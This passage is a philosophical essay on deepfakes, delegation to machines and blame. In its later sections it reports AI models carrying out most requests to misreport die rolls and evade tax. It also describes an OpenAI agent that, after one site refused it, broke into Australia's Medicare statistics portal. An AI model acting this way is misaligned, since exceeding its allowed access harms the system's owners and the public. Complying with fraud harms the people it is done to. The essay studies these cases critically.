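People who make fake political videos usually want viewers to believe them, whereas a man who keeps a deepfake to himself deceives nobody. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a video circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his people to surrender. It was a poor fake, and Zelensky called it a "childish provocation". Its makers could have printed a forged surrender order on leaflets instead, and it isn't obvious that the video was morally worse.

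In *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, Flattery and Miller (2024) define a dishonest act as one where someone intentionally distorts the facts as they see them, in a context they understand to be factual. The definition doesn't mention the medium, so the leaflet and the video are dishonest for the same reason. Flattery and Miller are inclined to think there is at least a pro tanto reason against any dishonest act. So far, act equivalence holds for lies.

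Someone might think the video is worse because it deceives the person watching it, perhaps more reliably than a leaflet would, or because it makes all video less useful as evidence, even to people who never see this one. A fake can do either without the other. For example, a video that everybody recognizes as fake may still lead people to doubt the next genuine recording.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

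The philosopher Regina Rini makes the complaint about lost evidence in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). We know most of what we know about public events because other people tell us, and she argues that recordings keep those people honest in two ways.

Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body, but he soon had to resign.

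More often, in Rini's view, recordings encourage honest accounts without being played, because people who know that a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it truthfully. In 2017 President Trump hinted on Twitter that he had tapes of his talks with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, though he had none. Rini thinks the hint only reminded the public that Comey, who must have known that presidents had taped people before, had good reason to tell the truth.

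We can use recordings to check what people say because recordings aren't themselves testimony. Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes* quotes Richard Moran's point that a photograph is still as good a record if we learn that the photographer isn't offering it as a true one, whereas a remark loses its value if we learn that the speaker isn't offering it as true.

Rini expects fakes to weaken this check through what she calls backstop crises. Nixon resigned in 1974 after the release of a tape in which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the Watergate investigation. She imagines him replying that someone had used software to imitate his voice. Even if most people disbelieved him, they would learn that a politician can reasonably dispute a tape. After enough such disputes, a recording would be only as trustworthy as whoever supplied it, so people could no longer use it to decide whose word to trust. She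 thinks this is a more serious danger than people believing fakes.

Photoshop has been around for decades without any such collapse, which Rini attributes to people falling back on video when they doubt a photograph. She argues that they have nothing similar to fall back on when they doubt a video. She also points out that video used to be hard to fake. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said no camera had caught it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. The videos were convincing because nobody could have faked a matching pair overnight. People could rely on video mostly because faking it took so much effort, just as their privacy was protected before GPS devices mostly because tracking them took so much effort.

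### How much a video tells the viewer

Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that fakes reduce the amount of information a video carries. As Cavedon-Taylor explains, Fallis borrows a definition from Brian Skyrms. A signal *R* carries the information that *S* is true if

P(*R* given *S*) > P(*R* given not-*S*)

and it carries more information as the first probability grows relative to the second. Fallis compares videos to the stripes of the venomous coral snake. Some harmless king snakes have similar stripes, and the more of them there are, the less the stripes tell a hiker about the danger.

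Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the mayor took a bribe. If he did, there is a 20% chance that a video of it will surface. If he didn't, the chance that a convincing video surfaces anyway is 0.1%, because few people could make one. When you see the video, the probability that he took the bribe rises to

(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 91%

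If cheap tools raise the 0.1% to 5%, the same video leaves you only about 17% sure. The video may be genuine, and the mayor may be a crook, but you no longer have good reason to think so.

Fallis told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019) that once fakes are cheap and easy, videos will be "no more probative, than a drawing". That follows only if viewers have nothing but the video itself to judge by. If the video of the mayor comes from a broadcaster that checks its footage, the chance that it is fake may still be close to 0.1%, however many fakes other people post.

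### A century of doctored photographs

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that trust in recordings always depended on checks like the broadcaster's, because photographers have been faking pictures since the 1840s. William Mumler sold double exposures as photographs of ghosts. After his trial in 1869, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert illustrated the crimes of the Paris Commune by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of real Communards. Film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, the same year that the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody fakes.

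Newspaper photography became more reliable through stricter professional norms, without needing better cameras. Reporters in the 1880s commonly invented details to add colour, but by the late 1890s they had made "fake" a term of abuse, and press photographers later did the same. Photographers who cared about their standing stopped doctoring news pictures, with some notorious exceptions. Habgood-Coote holds that when we believe a photograph, we rely on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, and on the people who punish cheating. Deceptive deepfakes break the rules of that practice, as misleading cuts and captions already did. They make video somewhat less reliable but don't make it a different kind of evidence.

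This is a strong reply to Rini, whose argument requires that recordings were once a check that didn't depend on trusting anyone. It is weaker against Fallis, whose argument was about degrees. The history is also only partly reassuring, since newspapers took decades after Mumler's ghost photographs to arrive at a working rule. Editors could enforce that rule by firing photographers, which they can't do to anonymous accounts.

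Habgood-Coote's argument also relied on the state of the technology in 2022, when fakes were poor and making a good one took a large collection of images, technical skill and often a talented impersonator. Good fakes no longer require all this. For an experiment in September 2024, psychologists made a convincing two-minute fake confession with software trained on a single three-minute clip of the actor.

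### The same scandal in video, audio and text

Experiments can test whether video deceives people more than print. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, hired a professional actor and worked with industry partners to fabricate a scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. In autumn 2020 they put it into an imitation Facebook feed, among real stories about the Democratic primary. Their two experiments used the same nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Some people received the scandal as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skit by an impersonator, while others saw an ordinary attack advertisement or no fake.

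The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. People liked Warren slightly less after the video than after the audio or text, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The video also wasn't significantly more damaging than the attack advertisement.

These were the tools of 2020, and today's are much better, but the improvement might matter less than one would expect because people seem to judge a clip largely by whether its content is plausible. In the second experiment, participants had to pick out the fakes among eight news clips, and 89% recognised one in which Trump announced his resignation before the election. Only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. Justice Everywhere's *The First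 Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice* gives a first-person example of seeing a fake photograph of Trump using a walker, believing it because it fitted earlier reports about his health, and scrolling on.

In an experiment with 2,085 people, however, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos suggesting a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, while the text versions didn't. Journalists' fact checks reduced the damage. An Irish experiment with homemade fakes of politicians such as Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald had a result closer to the American one. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the fakes could mislead people but might do no better than plain text.

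Dan's results and those of Barari and colleagues may both be right, since a video can lower someone's opinion of a politician without being more believable. If so, a lie told in video is sometimes worse than the same lie in print because it hurts its victim more. The claim that viewers are helpless against a realistic video has much less support.

### Viewers who know it is fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether a clear label solves the problem, as a defender of the tool might argue. Its three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional official called John Carter seemed to admit taking a bribe. The fake version, from 2022–23, put one actor's face on another's body. In the third, from 2024, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, and generative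 AI produced the whole fake. Before watching, some viewers read a warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake. The table gives the share in the second and third experiments who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| | No warning | Told that the video was fake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, face-swapped fake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real video | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Meat, AI-generated fake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
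| Meat, real video | 83.3% | 78.9% |

The warning helped, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on the fake video. When noise covered the incriminating words in the bribe video, only 10.4% thought Carter guilty because of the video. Some warned viewers didn't believe the warning, but in the third experiment, 15 of the 30 who accepted that the video was fake still used it as evidence.

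This result calls for caution because John Carter doesn't exist. People who watch a fake confession by a fictional man may answer as they would about a character in a film, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the set-up was ambiguous. Their groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people in each.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with much larger samples, of 1,250 British adults each. Everyone read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then saw an AI-generated woman on a podcast say that she had recognised the driver as a local politician. Viewers who had read that the video was a likely deepfake still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who never saw it. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the woman had convictions for fraud. The warning and the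 news of her convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect. This study also used invented people, but it had a proper comparison group. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar effect on a real politician. In 2021, researchers showed American viewers a doctored speech in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Their experiment included over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, and fakes hurt reputations even among viewers who recognised them as fake.

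The third experiment in the table also provides recent evidence on whether people can still tell synthetic video from real. Unwarned viewers relied on the AI-generated confession about as often as on the real one. But viewers overall, warned and unwarned, suspected the AI version more, so they could detect the difference to some extent. Spearing and colleagues found that British viewers suspected the podcast woman more when her artificial voice had a British accent than when it had an Indian one. They suggest that people notice oddities more easily in an accent they know well. If that is right, fakes will be hardest to catch when they show foreigners, as in videos from a distant war.

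### Dismissing a real recording

In late 2018 the president of Gabon, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after months out of sight following a stroke. Some opponents said it was a deepfake and that he was dead. Rini notes that the video was probably genuine and that the accusation contributed to a failed coup. This could happen without an actual fake because people knew that someone could have made one.

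The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that such doubts give guilty people. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports evidence for it from several studies. Politicians who called a real scandal fake gained support, including among voters outside their own party. But the excuse worked less well against video than against written reports. So as of May 2024, viewers still gave recordings some of the special weight that Rini feared recordings would lose.

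Viewers are most willing to reject a recording when it embarrasses their own side. Barari and colleagues showed people a genuine clip in which an open microphone caught President Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of the Republicans thought it was real, but only 20% of the Democrats did. For a genuine clip of Trump urging people to take precautions against COVID-19, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought it was real. The viewers who doubted these clips did so without being told they were fake, although the task did invite them to look for fakes.

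A false warning can do similar damage, as the table shows. Telling people that the real bribe video was a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. The same false warning had little effect when the video was the real confession about meat. Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It didn't make viewers more likely to call the real bribe video fake, but it made them less sure that Carter was guilty. They advise against such reminders, which seem to make people more doubtful without helping them tell which videos to doubt.

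### One photograph under three labels

*The Ethics of Seeing* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment that separates what people think of a picture from what they think of the tool. The researchers showed 709 adults three unedited photographs, one as it might appear on social media, one in the news and one in an advertisement. One group read that the pictures were unedited, another that someone had Photoshopped them, and a third that AI had generated them. All participants rated how acceptable and how unethical the pictures were, how authentic they looked and how far they departed from the truth.

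People judged altered pictures most harshly in the news, and pictures labelled as AI-generated raised the most ethical concern. The photographs were the same whatever the label, so fidelity can't explain the difference. Chin Wei Ho, answering a reader's question about the study, said the labels gave people a separate sense that the pictures departed from reality, and probably didn't change how realistic they looked. Statistically, that sense accounted for most of the fall in acceptance, and ratings of authenticity didn't account for it.

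So the label mattered because it indicated how the picture was connected to the world, which is a reasonable thing to care about. An unedited photograph of a flood shows that there was a flood. A Photoshopped one probably started from a real scene, while an AI-generated one may have started from only a written prompt. This explanation of why the AI label did worst isn't in the abstract, and plain dislike of AI could also have played a part. It also makes sense that people were strictest about news, because a news picture is meant to show that something happened, while people don't expect a shampoo advertisement to show how the model's hair normally looks.

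People already held news photographers to this standard before AI. Crippen recalls in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes* that Reuters dismissed an editor for publishing a freelance photographer's digitally altered pictures. The experiment measured opinions rather than harm, and the abstract doesn't give the size of the differences. But the results suggest that most people who object to AI in the news do so because they don't want to be misled about events, and would object to a skilled retoucher for the same reason.

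### One fake or a million

Crippen agrees with Wells that deepfakes will do less harm once people expect fakes. That is probably true of deception, but general suspicion further weakens video as evidence, because people who believe no videos are very hard to convince even with a real one.

Deception depends mainly on fidelity, because a single fake can deceive a viewer if it is realistic enough, however many others exist. Past a fairly low standard, though, extra realism seems to matter less than whether the story is plausible and whom it embarrasses. The loss of evidence depends mainly on how many fakes there are, although each has to pass for a real recording before it can dilute the real ones. In the mayor example, one perfect fake a year would hardly change the 0.1%, but thousands of passable ones would.

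Someone who fakes one video of a senator is to blame for deceiving voters and wronging her, about as much as if he had forged a letter that did the same damage. His share of the blame for the decline of video as evidence is usually tiny, unless his fake becomes famous enough to cause one of Rini's crises. As with machine-made imitations of an artist, the toolmaker is responsible for much more of the total. The fact that people also lie in print doesn't excuse it, because readers have always had to ask who wrote a pamphlet, while they could often believe a video from a complete stranger.

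Habgood-Coote's solution gives the least protection to bystanders whom nobody knows. Rini observes that phone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a public that didn't believe them. Newspapers can vouch for their photographers, and a government can vouch for its cameras, but a bystander who films an officer beating someone has no reputation to offer. Even if a second bystander has filmed the same scene from another angle, the officer's lawyer can now say that both videos are fake.

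## Delegating to a machine: intent when the instruction is vague

Someone who forges a video of a senator knows what it will show and wants people to believe it. A defender of new tools can use this to dismiss most worries about them. The makers of a forged leaflet and a forged video both mean to deceive, so they have done the same wrong, and the tool drops out because only intent matters. (De Ruiter, who made intent one of three tests for a deepfake, would not go that far.)

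This reply assumes that intent decides whether an act is wrong, which many philosophers deny. It also assumes that people form the same intentions whatever tool they have, and recent experiments suggest that they don't.

### Two bomber pilots

Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill 100 people who live next door. Another pilot kills 100 people by bombing their homes, hoping to frighten the enemy into surrender. Each raid shortens the war by a month. Many people think the factory raid could be permissible but the raid on the homes could not.

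The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, explains this by what the pilots intend. On the usual statement, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- the act is not wrong in itself
- the agent aims only at the good effect
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one

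The neighbours' deaths do nothing to stop the factory making shells, so they are a side effect. The other pilot needs people to die, because their deaths will frighten the rest.

T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that the doctrine confuses whether an act is permissible with how well the person decided to do it. Permissibility depends on the reasons for and against the act. The person's intent shows which of those reasons moved him, so it usually bears on his character and on how far others may blame him. If the pilot asked his commander whether he may bomb the factory, the commander would consider the factory, the houses and the state of the war. It would be odd for him to reply that it depends on what the pilot hopes for when he releases the bombs. Judith Jarvis Thomson had made this objection before Scanlon.

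Scanlon still condemns the raid on the homes. It destroys nothing of military use, and in his view spreading fear by killing civilians is not the kind of advantage that can justify their deaths. Both reasons hold whatever the pilot intends. But he accepts that intent can affect whether an act is permissible when the act is supposed to express an attitude, as a letter of condolence is, or when knowing the intent helps us predict what someone will do next.

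Michael Bratman pointed out in 1987 that a pilot who intends to kill civilians will avoid anything that might make them leave town before the raid, while a pilot who intends only to destroy a factory would be glad to see them go. An intention guides what a person does when circumstances change. When a person delegates a task to a machine, the instruction provides much of this guidance, and what the person wanted has no further influence unless the instruction conveys it.

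On both views, whether an act is wrong depends on more than intent. Double effect also requires that the good justify the bad, and a bigger bomb can change whether it does. On Scanlon's view, the facts about the act, including what the tool does, settle most cases. The reply is more plausible about blame, since a person who meant harm usually deserves more of it than one who didn't. But even for blame, the tool is irrelevant only if people would intend the same thing without it.

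### Ten die rolls and a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the study, 597 Americans each saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Ten reported sixes would earn 60 cents, while honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average.

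Some participants typed the numbers themselves. The others left the reporting to a simple program and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each possible roll, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a two. They could choose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. Or they could set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

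| How the numbers got reported | What a cheat had to do | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| By the participant | Type a false number | About 95% |
| By a program following rules | Specify which false number to report | About 75% |
| By a program learning from examples | Choose examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| By a program pursuing a goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

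In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty under each kind of instruction was nearly the same as in the table.

The 15% honesty rate that Köbis and colleagues found for the dial needs careful interpretation because it is close to chance. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have picked that one about 14% of the time. Their main results also held when they compared the numbers reported, so the programs did collect more money than the rolls justified. But some people may have left the dial near the middle as a compromise, without ever deciding to cheat. That would make the dial more worrying in one respect, because people could profit from false reports without deciding to cheat.

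Vagueness can't explain the whole table, either. A rule that turns twos into sixes is an explicit instruction to lie, yet honesty fell by 20 percentage points when people wrote rules instead of typing numbers. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps people found it easier to set up the cheating once, in advance, than to look at a two and type a six ten times.

### Profit without ordering the lie

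Köbis and colleagues explain the larger drops by the moral discomfort of cheating. Many people would like the extra money but don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as liars. Someone who writes a false rule has to state the lie, while someone who asks the machine for profit can leave it to find the method and say afterwards, even if only to himself, that he never told it to misreport anything.

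Morrow's formula, which the angry man with a gun illustrated, can represent this. Suppose cheating on every roll earns a person an extra 25 cents. If typing ten lies bothers him as much as losing 40 cents, the result is 25 − 40 = −15, and he reports honestly. If turning a dial bothers him only as much as losing 10 cents, the result is 25 − 10 = 15, and he cheats. (The 40 and 10 cents are invented.) He is equally greedy in both cases, but he forms a dishonest plan only with the dial.

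The doctrine of double effect doesn't help the person who sets the dial, because the false report is the only way the program can increase his earnings, not a side effect of the profit. The dial lets him intend the profit without specifying the means. That is a weak excuse in this game, since there is no honest way to report a higher number than the die shows. When a separate group of people saw the example reports, most of them correctly predicted what a program trained on each set would do.

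The excuse is better outside the laboratory, where a vague goal can be reached honestly or dishonestly. A landlord who tells software to raise income might expect it to find better tenants. But Köbis and colleagues mention rental software that fixed prices unlawfully and was advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". A landlord who read that and asked no questions would deserve some blame for the price fixing, though less than one who phoned his competitors to agree on the rent. The company that sold the software would deserve a good deal of blame.

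People gave conveniently vague instructions long before computers. In 1170, according to a famous story, Henry II of England asked in a rage whether no one would rid him of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Four knights took the hint and killed Becket in his cathedral. Henry could say that he had never ordered a murder, though he later did public penance for it. His words would have done no harm if the knights had ignored them.

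### Agents who refuse

Köbis and colleagues compared machines with human subordinates by asking 390 people to write instructions for the die game in ordinary English, some for a human agent and some for a language model. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

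About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. There was no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the machines were more likely to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. About half of the human agents who received such a request refused, even though they would have earned more by obeying. The gap remained when the researchers gave the machines the instructions written for humans and gave the humans those written for machines.

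A further experiment used tax instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had a person or a machine declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar kind of wrong. Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for maximum cheating. Participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines this time, wanting them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

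These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Köbis and colleagues also showed that toolmakers can change the rates. In the die game, reminding the models that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on three of the four. Adding a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's request worked much better, but a developer can't write a separate prohibition for every kind of cheating.

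Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite result for a game in which a group loses out unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. People in that game may gain from committing in advance to cooperate, whereas in the die game only their own honesty kept people from taking the money.

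The machine changed what some people were willing to ask for, and it also removed a subordinate who might have refused. If a person writes "report a six every time", the intent and the blame for writing it are the same whether a human or a model receives the instruction, but the lie is much more likely to happen with a model. A society that relied on reluctant clerks to stop some frauds loses a safeguard when models replace them, even if employers become no greedier.

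### A hand, a pole and a switch

People also judge a harm differently depending on how mechanical the means are. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) studied this with versions of the trolley problem in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. A runaway trolley is about to kill five railway workmen. A sixth workman stands on a footbridge above the track, wearing a backpack heavy enough to stop the trolley. Joe, a bystander, can save the five by making the sixth fall in front of it.

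In one version Joe pushes him with his hands, and in another with a pole. In two more, Joe opens a trapdoor with a switch, either from beside the man or from a distance. The victim, the motive and the outcome are the same in all four, so they make a good set of contrast pairs. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, gives the shares of people who found Joe's action acceptable:

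- pushing by hand: 31%
- pushing with a pole: 33%
- using a switch next to the man: 59%
- using a switch further away: 63%

Neither touching the man nor standing near him made a significant difference. It mattered whether the force that moved him came from Joe's own muscles, which Greene and colleagues call personal force. A pole transmits this force, while a switch releases a different one, in this case gravity. By their definition, shooting someone doesn't involve personal force either, because the explosion in the cartridge drives the bullet.

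Greene and colleagues asked participants how they expected each action to turn out in real life. The difference remained after they adjusted for the answers, so doubt that a push would stop a trolley does not fully explain it.

They then asked whether personal force still matters when the harm is a side effect. In one new case, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save the five, and he pushes a man off to clear his way. In another, he runs for the switch and collides with the man, knocking him off, as he knew he would. People judged the push more harshly than the collision, which they judged no more harshly than two cases in which Joe killed a man merely by diverting the trolley.

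The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed ratings of 19 other dilemmas from an earlier study. That study's scale ran from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

| | Harm is the means | Harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Personal force lowered the rating by 0.66 when the harm was the means, but made no significant difference when the harm was a side effect. Kagan had this sort of interaction in mind when he objected to Rachels. Intent changed the rating by 1.61 when the agent used his muscles and by only 0.67 when he didn't. In the new experiment, intent had no detectable effect without personal force.

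People seem to give intent the most weight when there is no mechanism between the agent and the victim. This is awkward for anyone who says that the tool is irrelevant because only intent matters.

### Whether the switch should matter

Greene thinks these judgments are biased. He compares the finding to evidence that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. That evidence alone doesn't show that the juries are unfair, but it does if we add that race ought to make no difference. Likewise, if muscle power ought to make no difference, people's verdicts about Joe are at least partly unreliable.

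The philosopher Selim Berker objected that such arguments really depend on the added premise about what ought to matter, which people can accept or reject without experiments. He also warned that once we identify the feature people are responding to, it may not seem irrelevant. Greene replied that nearly everyone accepts the premise about muscle power, whatever moral theory they hold, and that nobody could have learned without experiments how much muscle power sways them. He added that the pole and the nearby switch are so alike that any other difference between them could hardly matter morally.

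Greene seems right about Joe's act. The man on the footbridge dies either way and would have the same complaint. But judging Joe himself is different, because shoving a stranger to his death takes a readiness for violence that pulling a lever may not, and people might reasonably be more afraid of someone who can do it. Scanlon's distinction allows for this, since evidence about Joe's character needn't affect what he was permitted to do. Participants rated how acceptable the action was, but some may have let their opinion of Joe influence their answers, and the experiment can't show how many.

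*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people in 42 countries ranked three versions of the trolley problem in the same order of acceptability, although people in Eastern countries approved less of the sacrifice in general. This agreement doesn't settle whether there is a good reason for these reactions, since people in many countries also see much the same optical illusions.

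Greene's argument also doesn't show which judgment is mistaken. He uses it against the intuition that pushing the man is wrong. But if pushing him and flipping the switch deserve the same verdict, people may be judging the push too harshly or the switch too leniently. The second possibility matters more to someone worried about new tools. Giving a machine a written order takes even less physical force than flipping a switch, so people may too readily accept harms they cause this way. This is a guess, because none of these dilemmas involved a machine that chose its own means.

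### A break-in that nobody ordered

Early in the morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach, partly from nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

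OpenAI's security team later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through a public page without a password. It had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

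Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the breach happened during training and that the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public, and the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

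As far as these reports show, nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, even as a means to something else. If only intent mattered, there would be nothing to criticise except the delay. Yet a human researcher who got into the portal the same way, after another agency's website had kept him out, would plainly have done wrong. When its first route to the data failed, the agent looked for another, which resembled the persistence that Bratman describes. But its goal came from a task that seemed harmless.

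### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described the general problem in his 2004 article "The responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control it. When a machine learns from experience, its behaviour depends partly on things that nobody wrote or chose. Matthias argued that at some point nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed for what it does. The machine can't be blamed either, so no one is responsible for some harms.

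Nobody could reasonably have predicted that this agent would break into this portal on that morning, but people often deserve blame for harms they couldn't have stopped at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to brake before he hits a cyclist, and we blame him because he chose to drive drunk. Similarly, many of Matthias's critics trace the blame back to whoever decided to use the machine. Deborah Johnson has argued that a responsibility gap would result from human decisions, since people can decline to deploy a machine whose behaviour nobody can answer for. Sven Nyholm compares people who use such machines to supervisors, who set the goals, monitor the work and can step in.

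This reply works only if the person who used the machine could have foreseen the *kind* of harm it caused, as OpenAI could. Suppose, to invent a rate, that one run in 100 million ends in a break-in. In a billion runs the company should expect ten break-ins, though no engineer could say which runs they would happen in. But unlike the company that sells a million kitchen knives, OpenAI didn't have to give up its business to prevent the harm. It could have put tighter limits on what the agents could reach, or watched them more closely, and still trained its models.

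In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for what its models did and for how it responded. It doesn't claim that a gap exists. Albanese criticised that response at first but later called OpenAI constructive and open. Services Australia was at fault for leaving a weakness in the portal and a warning in its inbox, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI, just as an unlocked window doesn't excuse a burglar.

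Part of Matthias's gap remains. If OpenAI had hired a contractor to research medical spending and he had hacked the portal, he would deserve most of the blame, and OpenAI would deserve some for failing to supervise him. With an agent in his place, the company's share may grow, because no other person decided to commit the crime. But the company still doesn't deserve the blame due to someone who breaks in on purpose, so the total is smaller than in the contractor's case. People who want to see a hacker punished will be disappointed. Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016. It resembles the picture with no author, except that here there are victims who need compensation and repairs. A law can make the company pay for those without anyone deciding how much blame it deserves.

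Klenk (2025) explains in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that people naturally experience the output of such systems as the work of someone with intentions, because the systems hold conversations, seem to remember things and carry out plans in several steps. None of this shows that they have such mental states, according to Klenk, but it makes blaming the agent tempting when a vague instruction leaves the intent unclear. Headlines about an agent that "hacked Medicare" are accurate enough, but they make it easy to forget that a company was running it.

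### Where "tool" stops fitting

Huahai's defence of the word "tool" assumes a user who checks the results, such as a programmer who reads a model's code before using it. That assumption doesn't fit the Medicare breach. Nobody reviewed the agent's failed attempt on the health institute's site before it tried another one, and nobody decided that it should. The agent chose the target and the method, and the break-in was over long before anyone knew about it.

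The word "tool" fits a machine badly once it chooses between morally different means and acts before anyone can check the choice. The machine's intelligence matters less. A brilliant chess program is a tool because none of its choices could wrong anyone. Even the simple program behind the profit dial is a doubtful case, since it chose which numbers to falsify. But its user knew roughly what it would do, much as an attacker who sets agents on a company's network knows they will try to break in.

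An AI agent is more like a working dog than a hammer. A sheepdog responds to commands but picks its own route, and it may bite a walker on the way. The dog isn't morally responsible, but its owner is responsible for knowing its temperament, training it and keeping it away from strangers if it bites. The comparison fails in one respect, because OpenAI created its agent by training it, whereas a shepherd trains a dog he didn't design.

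Calling the agent "just a tool" wouldn't have helped OpenAI, which was its user as well as its maker. The phrase would do more harm if a customer had given a public version the same task and it had broken into the same portal. Calling the agent a tool would then put all the blame on the customer, who wanted some figures on medical spending and had little reason to expect a crime, even though the developer would have known far more about what its agents do when a website keeps them out.

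## Cyber attacks with tools that defenders also use

Nobody at OpenAI asked an agent to break into the Medicare portal, but many organisations pay outsiders to try to break into their systems. These specialists, called penetration testers, report the weaknesses they find so that the client can fix them before criminals exploit them. Testers and criminals use much of the same software, and a program that finds a way into a network works for either.

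The tool-neutrality argument is strongest in security, because a tester and a thief can do the same things to the same computer until the tester writes a report and the thief sells the data. By contrast, a hunter and a murderer point the same rifle at different targets, and a fashion retoucher and a stalker make different pictures with Photoshop. Miller's principle gives little reason to object to a program that both testers and thieves use, since defenders have a use for nearly every feature. Even a feature that hides the intruder helps a client who wants to know whether the alarms work.

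### The owner's permission

A security test differs from a crime because the system's owner has agreed to it. The main American and British laws against hacking, from 1986 and 1990, both define the basic offence as unauthorised access.

In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test its security, and they carried a letter saying so. The sheriff objected that the building belonged to the county, so the state had no right to let anyone break into it. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later. The dispute was about who could give permission, and settling it didn't require examining the men's tools.

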